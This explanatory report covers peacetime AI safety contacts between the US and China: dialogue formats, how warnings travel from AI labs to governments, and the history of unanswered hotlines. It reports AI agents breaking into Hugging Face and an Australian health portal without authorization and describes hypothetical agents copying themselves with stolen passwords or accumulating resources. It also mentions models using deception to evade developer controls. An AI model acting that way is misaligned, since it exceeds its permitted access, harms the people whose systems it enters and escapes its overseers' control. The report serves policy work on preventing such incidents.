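# Peacetime AI Safety Contacts Between Rival States: Choosing Participants and Formats

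## What peacetime AI safety contacts are and what they are for

A peacetime AI safety contact is a person or office in one state that people in a rival state already know how to reach about dangerous events involving artificial intelligence. The term covers a diplomat who leads a delegation once a year, an engineer who tests AI models for a government, a professor who has met the same foreign colleagues since 2019, and a duty officer who can be reached by telephone. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, which lead the world in advanced AI and have little trust in each other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

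American officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. An executive order of late September 2026 introduced the phrase, which for now covers the same technologies as the older legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. An "SI dialogue" is therefore a dialogue about existing AI. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human.

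### AI emergencies

An AI emergency is a sudden event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. This definition is close to the one Karson and Koh proposed in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* for a notice system between Washington and Beijing. They leave out slow problems, such as a model whose performance decays over months, because those need steady repair rather than an urgent response. How large a response counts as "large-scale" remains open. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA, the U.S. government's broadcaster, that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident.

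Three kinds of emergency come up most often. One begins with an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take many steps by itself, such as running code or logging in to websites. An agent may leave the computers its developer meant to keep it on and enter systems in another country, as Australia said an OpenAI agent did with a government health portal in 2026. The developer may not notice for some time, and the other country sees an intruder without knowing whether a person is directing it.

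Another begins when a criminal group steals the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and strip out the developer's safeguards. Copies can spread quickly through many countries, and no government can recall them. Washington and Beijing would then face the same thieves. Lawmakers have begun to treat such thefts as a separate category. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of weights and events involving loss of control, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. New York's RAISE Act allows about 72 hours for a notice, which may suit a regulator but is far too long for another country whose hospitals are going offline.

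The hardest case for diplomats is when an AI system carries out a cyberattack that looks like an act of state. Suppose Chan's hospital is in Shanghai and the traffic comes from servers in Virginia. Chinese officials will ask who ordered the attack. If nobody did, the people best placed to say so are in Washington, but a guilty government would say the same, so a bare denial is not very convincing. A denial is more credible if it includes the name of the model, the time it went astray and a way of recognising its traffic, because Chinese engineers can check these details against their own records. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile, state-directed attacks to other channels, which is sensible, though in the first hours neither side may know which kind of attack it faces.

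### Why each side would want to reach the other

In all of these cases, each government has information the other needs. Officials in the country where the system came from can ask the developer what it is, what task it had and how to stop it. Officials in the country where the damage falls can see what the system is doing now. Sharing this information is in both governments' own interest, because the affected country wants the damage to end and the country of origin wants to avoid retaliation for something it never ordered. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the new arrangements in similar terms in November 2026, citing prompt warning of serious incidents and fewer misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

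Rival states can have reason to talk even when neither is at fault. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which China learns that a civilian AI system in a third country has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and probing systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing might want to call Washington, and the two might have only minutes to act together.

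American officials worry that China will ask for concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh answer that neither side has a motive to use a channel as leverage when both believe they gain from it. That holds only while the two governments see the danger in roughly the same way, which they may not do during a dispute over Taiwan. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, adds that either government may want talks without action, to look responsible or to stall binding rules. So the existence of talks is weak evidence that anyone could use them in an emergency.

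The oldest argument for arranging contacts beforehand is that they make communication faster in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed them that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. Ruhl recalls that the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph runner, and that the ambassador could only hope the runner would not dawdle.

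But a fast line does not help much if the people at its two ends are strangers. They may not mean the same thing by the same words. Kimmel notes that when President Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", the phrase may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreigners. An American who reports a "loss of control" needs to know how the listener will interpret it. Strangers also have no procedure to fall back on, since AI incidents are a new category and neither government has shared definitions for them. And they cannot easily judge each other's honesty, because they have no past dealings to weigh a warning against.

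The historical evidence for this is thin, as Ruhl concedes, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the hotline. The known cases are mixed. In 2020, after American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly used the military line to reassure his counterpart. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defence secretary tried to call on the same line, but the Chinese military did not connect him.

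### Dialogues, lines, channels, groups and points of contact

Officials and journalists often use "dialogue", "hotline" and "channel" as though they were the same thing. They differ mainly in what sets them going.

| Arrangement | What it is | What sets it going |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A series of meetings between delegations on a broad subject | The calendar |
| Crisis line | A dedicated telephone, video or text link between governments or armed forces | A caller in a crisis |
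| Notification channel | An agreed route and form for telling the other government that an incident has happened or may be under way | An incident of an agreed kind |
| Working group | A small standing body of specialists with a narrow task | The calendar, and work between meetings |
| Point of contact | A person or office that a government formally names to receive and send messages on a set subject | A message from the other side |

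A notification channel is an understanding about which events deserve a message, what the message should contain and who reads it. It can run over an existing crisis line, which is the equipment that carries the messages. In 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents, using the hotline they had set up in 1963. Ruhl suggests that the United States and China could do the same for AI. One difficulty is that their military line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh.

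A notification also differs from the ordinary exchange of information in a dialogue. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, describes information sharing as continuous and running in several directions, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. Karson and Koh borrow the distinction but prefer the word "notification" for notices between governments, because "reporting" suggests a duty owed to a regulator and neither power will accept the other as its regulator.

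The US and Chinese militaries already have working groups. According to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, officers met under the two countries' maritime safety agreement in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, reviewed how their rules for encounters at sea and in the air had worked, and agreed on the topics for 2027.

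One of these arrangements can support another. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes one standing body, with subgroups, that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Officials would use the dialogue to set up the notification channel and later fix problems with it.

### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

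Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments. Track 2 involves only private experts, such as academics, retired officials and laboratory researchers. Track 1.5 includes both officials and private experts, with the officials attending in a personal capacity. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "Track Two" in 1981, though the practice is older.

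At unofficial Track 1.5 meetings, officials can go beyond their talking points and float ideas without committing anyone, and the talks can continue when official ones break down, according to the US Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*. Track 2 talks can build trust among the same group of people over years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, cites a US–China dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019 as an example of Track 1.5, and credits it with frank exchanges even at times of tension. In AI, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run Track 2 talks since 2019, and these helped prepare the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

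Unofficial talks cannot replace official ones. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". But a track describes only the meeting, so an official who makes no commitments at a Track 1.5 workshop may be able to commit a ministry once back in the office, and will still know the people from the workshop.

### The bodies that recur

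The American technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but much of the writing on US–China talks uses the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, with the task of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities. This makes it a contact for American companies but not necessarily for Beijing. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, in November 2026 it had only $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

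The State Department conducts American diplomacy and houses the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which already handles messages about nuclear arms. The Treasury, the US finance ministry, has little history with AI but matters here because Bessent led the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains.

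In China, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts diplomacy, and the head of its arms control department also coordinates the ministry's work on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party, is the lead AI regulator. It issues the rules and oversees the security assessments that models undergo before release. Asia Society's analysts find that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models, so CAISI has no exact counterpart there.

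Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is CAISI's closest counterpart. The institute's budget is about eight times as large as CAISI's, according to AP.

### Three tests for a contact

Whatever the format, its worth in an emergency depends on the people it connects. Three questions, each with a yes or no answer, sort the useful contacts from the rest:

- Reachable: would this contact answer within the time the emergency allows, at any hour and during a political quarrel?
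- Authoritative: may this contact speak for the government, or get a decision in time from someone who may?
- Technically fluent: could this contact understand a report on an AI system's behaviour, ask the right questions and judge how serious it is?

The questions are best asked about a particular person or office and a particular emergency, with "probably" counted as a no. A contact who replies within a day would be fast enough for a suspected theft that investigators are still confirming, but too slow to help against an agent that is already inside a power company.

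The first test is based on past calls that nobody answered. The other two are based on what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know most about testing models often lack the power to make decisions, and the decision-makers cannot evaluate a model.

Suppose that an American laboratory finds one of its AI agents loose in a Chinese freight company's network, and US officials call the night desk at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The duty officer answers within two minutes and is authorized to accept the message on the government's behalf. The message says that the agent holds valid passwords and is starting copies of itself on other machines. The officer writes this down correctly but does not realize that the copying is the urgent part, or ask whether cancelling the passwords would stop it. The note is left for the morning meeting, and the agent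 can keep copying itself overnight. To address this weakness, Karson and Koh suggest pairing the ministry, which they judge to lack technical expertise, with specialists from the CAC.

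## How a warning travels from an AI laboratory to a rival government

A warning about a dangerous AI system passes through many people before it reaches a foreign government. Someone at the laboratory must notice a problem, and someone must judge how serious it is. The company then tells its own government, where an official decides whether to tell the other country. If the official does, people there read, translate and interpret the message, and one of them replies. The warning goes no further if any of these people fails to act.

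Two incidents in 2026 show how long the steps can take. Neither involved a rival government, but both began with AI agents entering somebody else's computers without the knowledge of the agents' developer, which is one of the emergencies a US–China channel would have to handle.

### The dates of the two incidents

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the Reuters report *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had hacked it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI realized only after the announcement that the agents were its own, and the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies"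 but did not describe any. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf confirmed the dates of the intrusion and of the first contact on the record.

The warning took much longer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent opened files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and emailed the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

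| Event | Hugging Face | Australian health portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | Between 16 July and about 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | On or around 20 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI or the victim tells the public | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 24 September (Australia) |

Emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November make it possible to check these dates. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States, and the email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but just under 83 days passed. OpenAI's security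 team had a written record of the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach and about four weeks before the email.

### Noticing the problem

A warning depends first on the laboratory's security and monitoring staff. They need records of what each agent did and a way to spot the alarming ones quickly. OpenAI had records of its agents' work in June, but found the Australian breach only when it went back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on computers to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

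A laboratory that finds a breach by searching old records cannot warn a government within hours of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off when one uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is only one case, reported by the company itself, but it suggests that much of the delay in the summer was avoidable.

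Sometimes the victim notices a breach first, as Hugging Face did, but Australia did not. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), and Kwon agreed that without OpenAI's email nobody might ever have discovered it. Wei and Heim studied other industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They found that different people often hold different parts of the information about an accident, and they favour collecting reports from many of them.

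A channel between the two governments should carry questions as well as warnings. A Chinese official who finds an unfamiliar AI agent in a hospital network could ask Washington whether an American laboratory has lost control of one. The question might reach the laboratory before its staff had noticed anything.

### Judging how serious it is

Once the staff know, safety managers, lawyers and executives usually decide what to do. They need permission to speak before they have all the facts. Kwon explained that OpenAI waited four weeks because it wanted to understand more before it spoke to anyone affected. Its staff also saw the breach as a technical matter and wrote to technical people instead of ministers. Kwon said the company had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

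However, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns in a May 2026 issue brief that deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that the company has already found the cause.

OpenAI's first message to Australia proved unreliable. The company wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Australia could treat this as a correction, but Chinese officials who received two such messages from Washington might decide that the first had been a lie. Waiting had not prevented the error, since the company had already spent four weeks checking before it wrote. A laboratory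 would do better to write early and mark which statements it has confirmed and which it only suspects.

### What laboratories must report to their own governments

The company then has to tell its own government. Its staff need to know which office to tell and by when, and that office needs people who can act on the warning. The rules are recent and uneven. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. The United States had only proposals, though two states have since passed laws.

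As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a limit of about 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under both laws, the first official to learn of an incident will often work for a state government, and someone must then inform the federal officials who deal with Beijing. The federal government's closest link to the laboratories is CAISI's testing agreements, which are voluntary. Karson and Koh propose extending that relationship to cover incidents.

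China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to give users a way to report problems and to notify the government of "illegal content." The duty to notify concerns what a chatbot writes and does not obviously cover an agent loose in a foreign network. Separate CAC rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators at most four hours to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents to the agency's provincial offices. That deadline is much shorter than any in California, but the rules concern damage to networks in general and were not written for AI developers whose systems harm someone else's network.

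Even when the rules are clear, a laboratory that expects a fine has a reason to report as little as it can. Wei and Heim point out that systems meant to teach safety lessons rarely work well when they are also used to punish. American aviation deals with this by running at least eight separate voluntary reporting programmes for people such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians. A useful rule for an AI emergency might be that a prompt warning does not count against the company that sends it, whatever the later investigation finds.

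Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He reasons that a government cannot pass on a warning it has never received, so a channel between the two would get little use if their laboratories told them little.

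Karson and Koh, writing before the September agreement, accept part of this. They say that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped and that poor visibility at home could cause confusion abroad. But they argue that AI risks are advancing quickly, a bilateral channel will itself take time to set up, and waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long. A voluntary channel also places little burden on either country.

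They have the stronger argument about timing, because governments hear of incidents in other ways. According to Satter and colleagues, the FBI knew of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI also wrote to Australia although no law required it to. Triolo's point still limits what a channel can do, because silence means very little when reports are not compulsory. If Beijing asks whether an agent is American and Washington has heard nothing, Washington can only honestly say that it does not know.

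### Deciding whether to tell the other country

An official now has to decide whether the incident justifies a message to a rival. To do so, the official needs a trigger, meaning an agreed description of the events that call for a notice, written before any incident occurs. Without one, every case becomes a new political decision, and there are always reasons to wait. The message may embarrass an American company, reveal what a model can do, or give the other side something to complain about.

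Analysts have proposed several triggers for a warning. Triolo thinks a likely one is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm. Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Karson and Koh would include misuse by private groups, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended cross-border effects, if the danger is urgent and large.

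*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme, with eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event call for immediate escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm: a model helping someone towards a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system. The response to other incidents depends on how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is reversible. The scheme classes each incident as escalate, alert or discard.

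The proposals give different results when applied to two simple cases.

| Proposed trigger | Agent enters a foreign government portal, no serious harm | Thieves steal weights and have not yet used them |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorized access by an agent | Yes | No |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | No | No |
| Karson and Koh: urgent, large-scale danger from a shared risk | Probably not | Yes |
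| Gomez and colleagues: immediate escalation without confirmed harm | Only if it counts as loss of control | Yes |

The table is a little unfair to Triolo and Chan, who offered their triggers as likely examples, but it shows the weakness of waiting for harm. Stolen weights do no damage while they sit on a thief's computer, but that is the only time governments have much chance of finding the copies. Once the thieves have used the model to attack a water company, the harm is easy to confirm, but the copies may have spread widely. Even then, the laboratory may not see the damage, because it happens on other people's machines.

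Existing laws still mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. SB 53 covers stolen weights, but Gomez and colleagues point out that the theft counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They find that only one of the law's triggers, a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, applies without confirmed harm. The EU's AI Act also requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. By contrast, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of a few diseases, such as smallpox, because by the time the numbers are alarming it is too late to contain the outbreak.

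Deciding which near misses to report is harder. Suppose an AI agent reaches the controls of a Chinese power station and a technician happens to switch off the right computer. Nothing breaks, but other copies of the same model may be running elsewhere. A rule based on damage would not cover this event, while a rule covering every near miss could overwhelm the receiving office, since OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents by October. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary exchange instead of formal reporting. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025, similarly recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses.

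That division also seems right between two governments, if the voluntary route exists, but it requires care in deciding what counts as minor. When Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten incidents, they classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One of the three discarded incidents was a near miss involving an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. The exercise tested the scheme on paper and cannot show how officials would use it under pressure.

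A practical arrangement would use two thresholds. Stolen weights or an uncontrolled agent still active abroad would call for immediate notice, even before anyone has confirmed harm. Near misses and minor intrusions could wait for a regular exchange between specialists. Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on what "uncontrolled" means, but they can do that before an emergency.

### Delivering, reading and answering the message

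After the decision, somebody has to send the message to an address where the right person will see it. OpenAI's email to Australia went to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency has a round-the-clock security centre, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Even a well-staffed organization can be hard to reach if the particular address or telephone number isn't closely watched.

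OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability", so the agency's staff handled it like any such tip and checked whether the weakness was real. With a weekend in between, they confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, five days after the email. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. The warning might have travelled faster if OpenAI had begun by saying that an AI agent had already entered a government system, and on what date.

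All this happened between friendly countries with a common language. A Chinese duty officer would also need a translation and would have to know which ministry should receive the warning. China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, so officials at least have a domestic category to act under. Karson and Koh see the CAC as a good recipient because it could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. Whichever side receives a warning, its specialists matter as much as the sender's. The Future Society's experts doubted that regulators usually have the expertise to interpret what developers tell them.

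The reply to a warning is easy to forget. OpenAI had offered to brief Services Australia's security teams and supply evidence, but the agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. That date is less certain than the others because it comes from the Guardian by way of a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Such a delay keeps each side from getting information it needs from the other. Without a quick acknowledgement, the sender also cannot tell whether the recipient hasn't read the warning or is choosing not to reply. The second is a real possibility, since Beijing has left crisis calls unanswered before.

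### How the chances multiply

Nobody has measured how often each of these steps succeeds, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that five things must happen for a warning to arrive. The laboratory notices the problem, judges it serious and tells its government, an official decides to notify, and the message reaches the right desk. Suppose also that each of them happens nine times in ten, provided that the ones before it have happened. The chance that the warning arrives is then

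0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent. If the warning is to do any good, someone must also understand it and send a reply. With two more steps at nine in ten, the chance falls to 48 per cent.

If the laboratory notices only three incidents in ten, while each of the other four steps still works nine times in ten, only about 20 per cent of warnings arrive. Even if the other four steps never failed, the figure could not rise above 30 per cent. If the laboratory improves to four in ten, 26 per cent of warnings arrive. The same ten-point improvement in any other step, from nine in ten to certainty, gives only 22 per cent. In general, raising a step's chance of success from p to p + d multiplies the whole chain's chance of success by 1 + d/p, so a given improvement helps most where p is smallest. Improving the weakest step may cost more than improving a strong one, though, and adding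 a second route around the weakest step may cost less than either.

A political quarrel can weaken several steps at once. If the official's decision to notify and the delivery of the message each have a one in two chance of success, and the three steps inside the laboratory each stay at nine in ten, only 18 per cent of warnings arrive. Tests in quiet months would not reveal this, because both weakened steps would appear reliable then.

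The total delay is the sum of the delays at each step, so the longest one matters most. In the Australian case, 92 days passed between the breach and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it, and OpenAI sent its email only after 83 of them. A better line between governments could have shortened only the last nine days. If an agent had still been active in a hospital network, though, even nine days would have been far too long.

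## Who has the authority to answer

When a duty officer receives a foreign warning at night, some responses need far more permission than others. Writing the message down commits nobody, and confirming receipt commits the government to very little. Asking a question about the model shows the other side what the officer does not know. Stating that no Chinese laboratory has lost control of an agent could end a career if it were false, and promising to shut something down requires somebody who can order the shutdown.

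The sender of an AI warning most needs the other side to confirm receipt and ask questions, and these are also the easiest replies to authorize. Since 1999, though, American callers have often failed to get even a confirmation from Beijing.

### How clearance works in each capital

American officials some way down the hierarchy can often make decisions during a conversation, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) by Freeman and McFarland, two China specialists who used to work at the US Institute of Peace. In the Chinese system, they write, orders travel down better than information travels up, so officials below the top leadership have little power to decide anything. Officials who deal directly with a foreign government also risk being accused of being under foreign influence. Chinese officials therefore don't want to talk to Washington until the leaders have consulted the relevant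 parts of the Party and the state and settled on a response, which may take days or longer.

Senior officers in China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), may not speak to foreign forces in a crisis until civilian Party leaders have approved their talking points, according to *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022). David Sedney, who negotiated the US–China military line for the Pentagon, described the effect in a 2023 AP report carried by Setopati, a Nepali news site. Chinese staff answered American test calls and thanked callers for holiday greetings. When an American raised anything more sensitive, the staff said they would check and call back once their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen".

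The person who answers a hotline may not work for the body that has to respond. In Mishra's *China* (2024), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment said that a telecommunications directorate at the centre of the Chinese system receives hotline messages and forwards them. On the defence line, the directorate reportedly decides which military organization gets each message. Zhao warns that little about these arrangements is public.

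The contrast with Washington is one of degree. In 2021 the public learned that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had reassured his Chinese counterpart by telephone during the last months of the Trump presidency. His spokesman said such calls were among his regular duties, according to Axios' *Pentagon confirms top general reassured China during last days of Trump* (2021). But even Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, stressed that the defense secretary had told him to make the October 2020 call, Task & Purpose reported.

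### The record from 1999 to 2016

In 1998 Washington and Beijing set up a telephone link between their presidents. The first test came in 1999, when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001 a US Navy intelligence plane collided with a Chinese fighter and had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. Writers often cite both cases as proof that Beijing does not pick up, but they disagree on whether it ignored the calls or answered late. The fullest accounts come from Freeman and McFarland and from Morris and Marcrum. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, gives another version of the 2001 case.

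| Account | Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Aircraft collision, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and McFarland | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador |
| Karson and Koh | Calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered | Calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered |
| Morris and Marcrum | – | Nobody used the presidential hotline, and China answered no calls for 24 hours |
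| American Foreign Policy Council | – | Neither the military nor the foreign ministry returned high-level calls, and the ambassador waited 12 hours for a meeting |

Some of these differences may arise because the callers were trying to reach different people. An ambassador could get through to the foreign ministry after 12 hours while the Pentagon was still waiting for the PLA. But that can't explain the disagreement over whether anybody called on the presidential hotline in 2001, which the published accounts do not settle. All of them agree that Beijing stayed silent for at least half a day.

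The American and Chinese militaries agreed on their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalled of the line: "No one answered. It just rang." It took about 24 hours for officials from the two militaries to speak.

Karson and Koh report that calls on this line require 48 hours' notice, but the two sides agreed to an exception for emergencies in the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). During a crisis, either side may request a call without notice. The other should reply in writing within 24 hours and may offer a different officer if the one requested is unavailable. If they cannot agree on a time, either may delegate the call to someone more junior.

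However, the mechanism is voluntary, and a government that refuses an urgent call in writing within a day has followed the procedure. The request must name the caller, the person called and the reason, which suits a conversation between ministers better than a message asking someone to cancel passwords within ten minutes.

In 2016, the year after the two sides agreed on these rules, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Its crew acknowledged the American radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. Freeman and McFarland believe that nobody used the defence line, as do Morris and Marcrum.

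### The call that worked

In the autumn of 2020, Chinese leaders feared that President Trump would attack China to improve his chances of re-election, an "October surprise". Freeman and McFarland credit participants in private Track 2 talks with helping to alert American defence officials to these fears. On 22 October senior Pentagon leaders held a video conference at which Milley was told to contact his Chinese counterpart, according to a timeline in The Washington Times (2021). He spoke to General Li Zuocheng by video on 30 October.

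In the best-known success of the defence line, eight days passed between the instruction and the call. On 29 October, the day before the two generals spoke, a PLA spokesman said that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had assured China he had no plans to start a crisis, so at least part of the reassurance had reached Beijing by another official route. The remark fits the Washington Times's reading that there was no real alarm, but it fits equally well with an alarm that Esper's message had calmed. The Pentagon's 2021 report to Congress accepted that Beijing had seen a serious threat, according to Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War*.

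Private participants could pass on the worry without anyone's permission, but only officials could give an answer that Beijing would rely on. Chinese officials also initiated contact that year, so they can do so when their own leaders are frightened. Defence Minister Wei Fenghe called Esper in August to say that both sides should avoid conflict, according to the South China Morning Post, and on 31 December the Chinese side asked for another call with Milley.

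### From Pelosi's visit to the balloon

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. Neither Milley nor Lloyd Austin, by then defense secretary, could reach his Chinese counterpart. Sources disagree about whether China formally suspended the defence line, though this would have made little difference to American callers. Karson and Koh write that it never did, while UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the hotline that month and agreed to restore it in November 2023.

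In February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Austin and Wei, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says*. Wei declined, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Top-level military contact resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed to it in November 2023, and the two countries' highest-ranking officers spoke the next month, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Brown Speaks With Chinese Counterpart*. That was 16 months after Pelosi's visit, although Austin and Wei had met once in Cambodia in between.

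### Why Beijing does not pick up

Wei refused, and the need for clearance explains a delay better than a refusal. Freeman and McFarland offer two further reasons. First, Beijing regards crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. Second, the two governments disagree about what a crisis is. In 2020 Beijing thought an attack might be coming and welcomed a call that clarified American intentions. In 2023 it thought the United States had committed an offence and now wanted an easy conversation about it.

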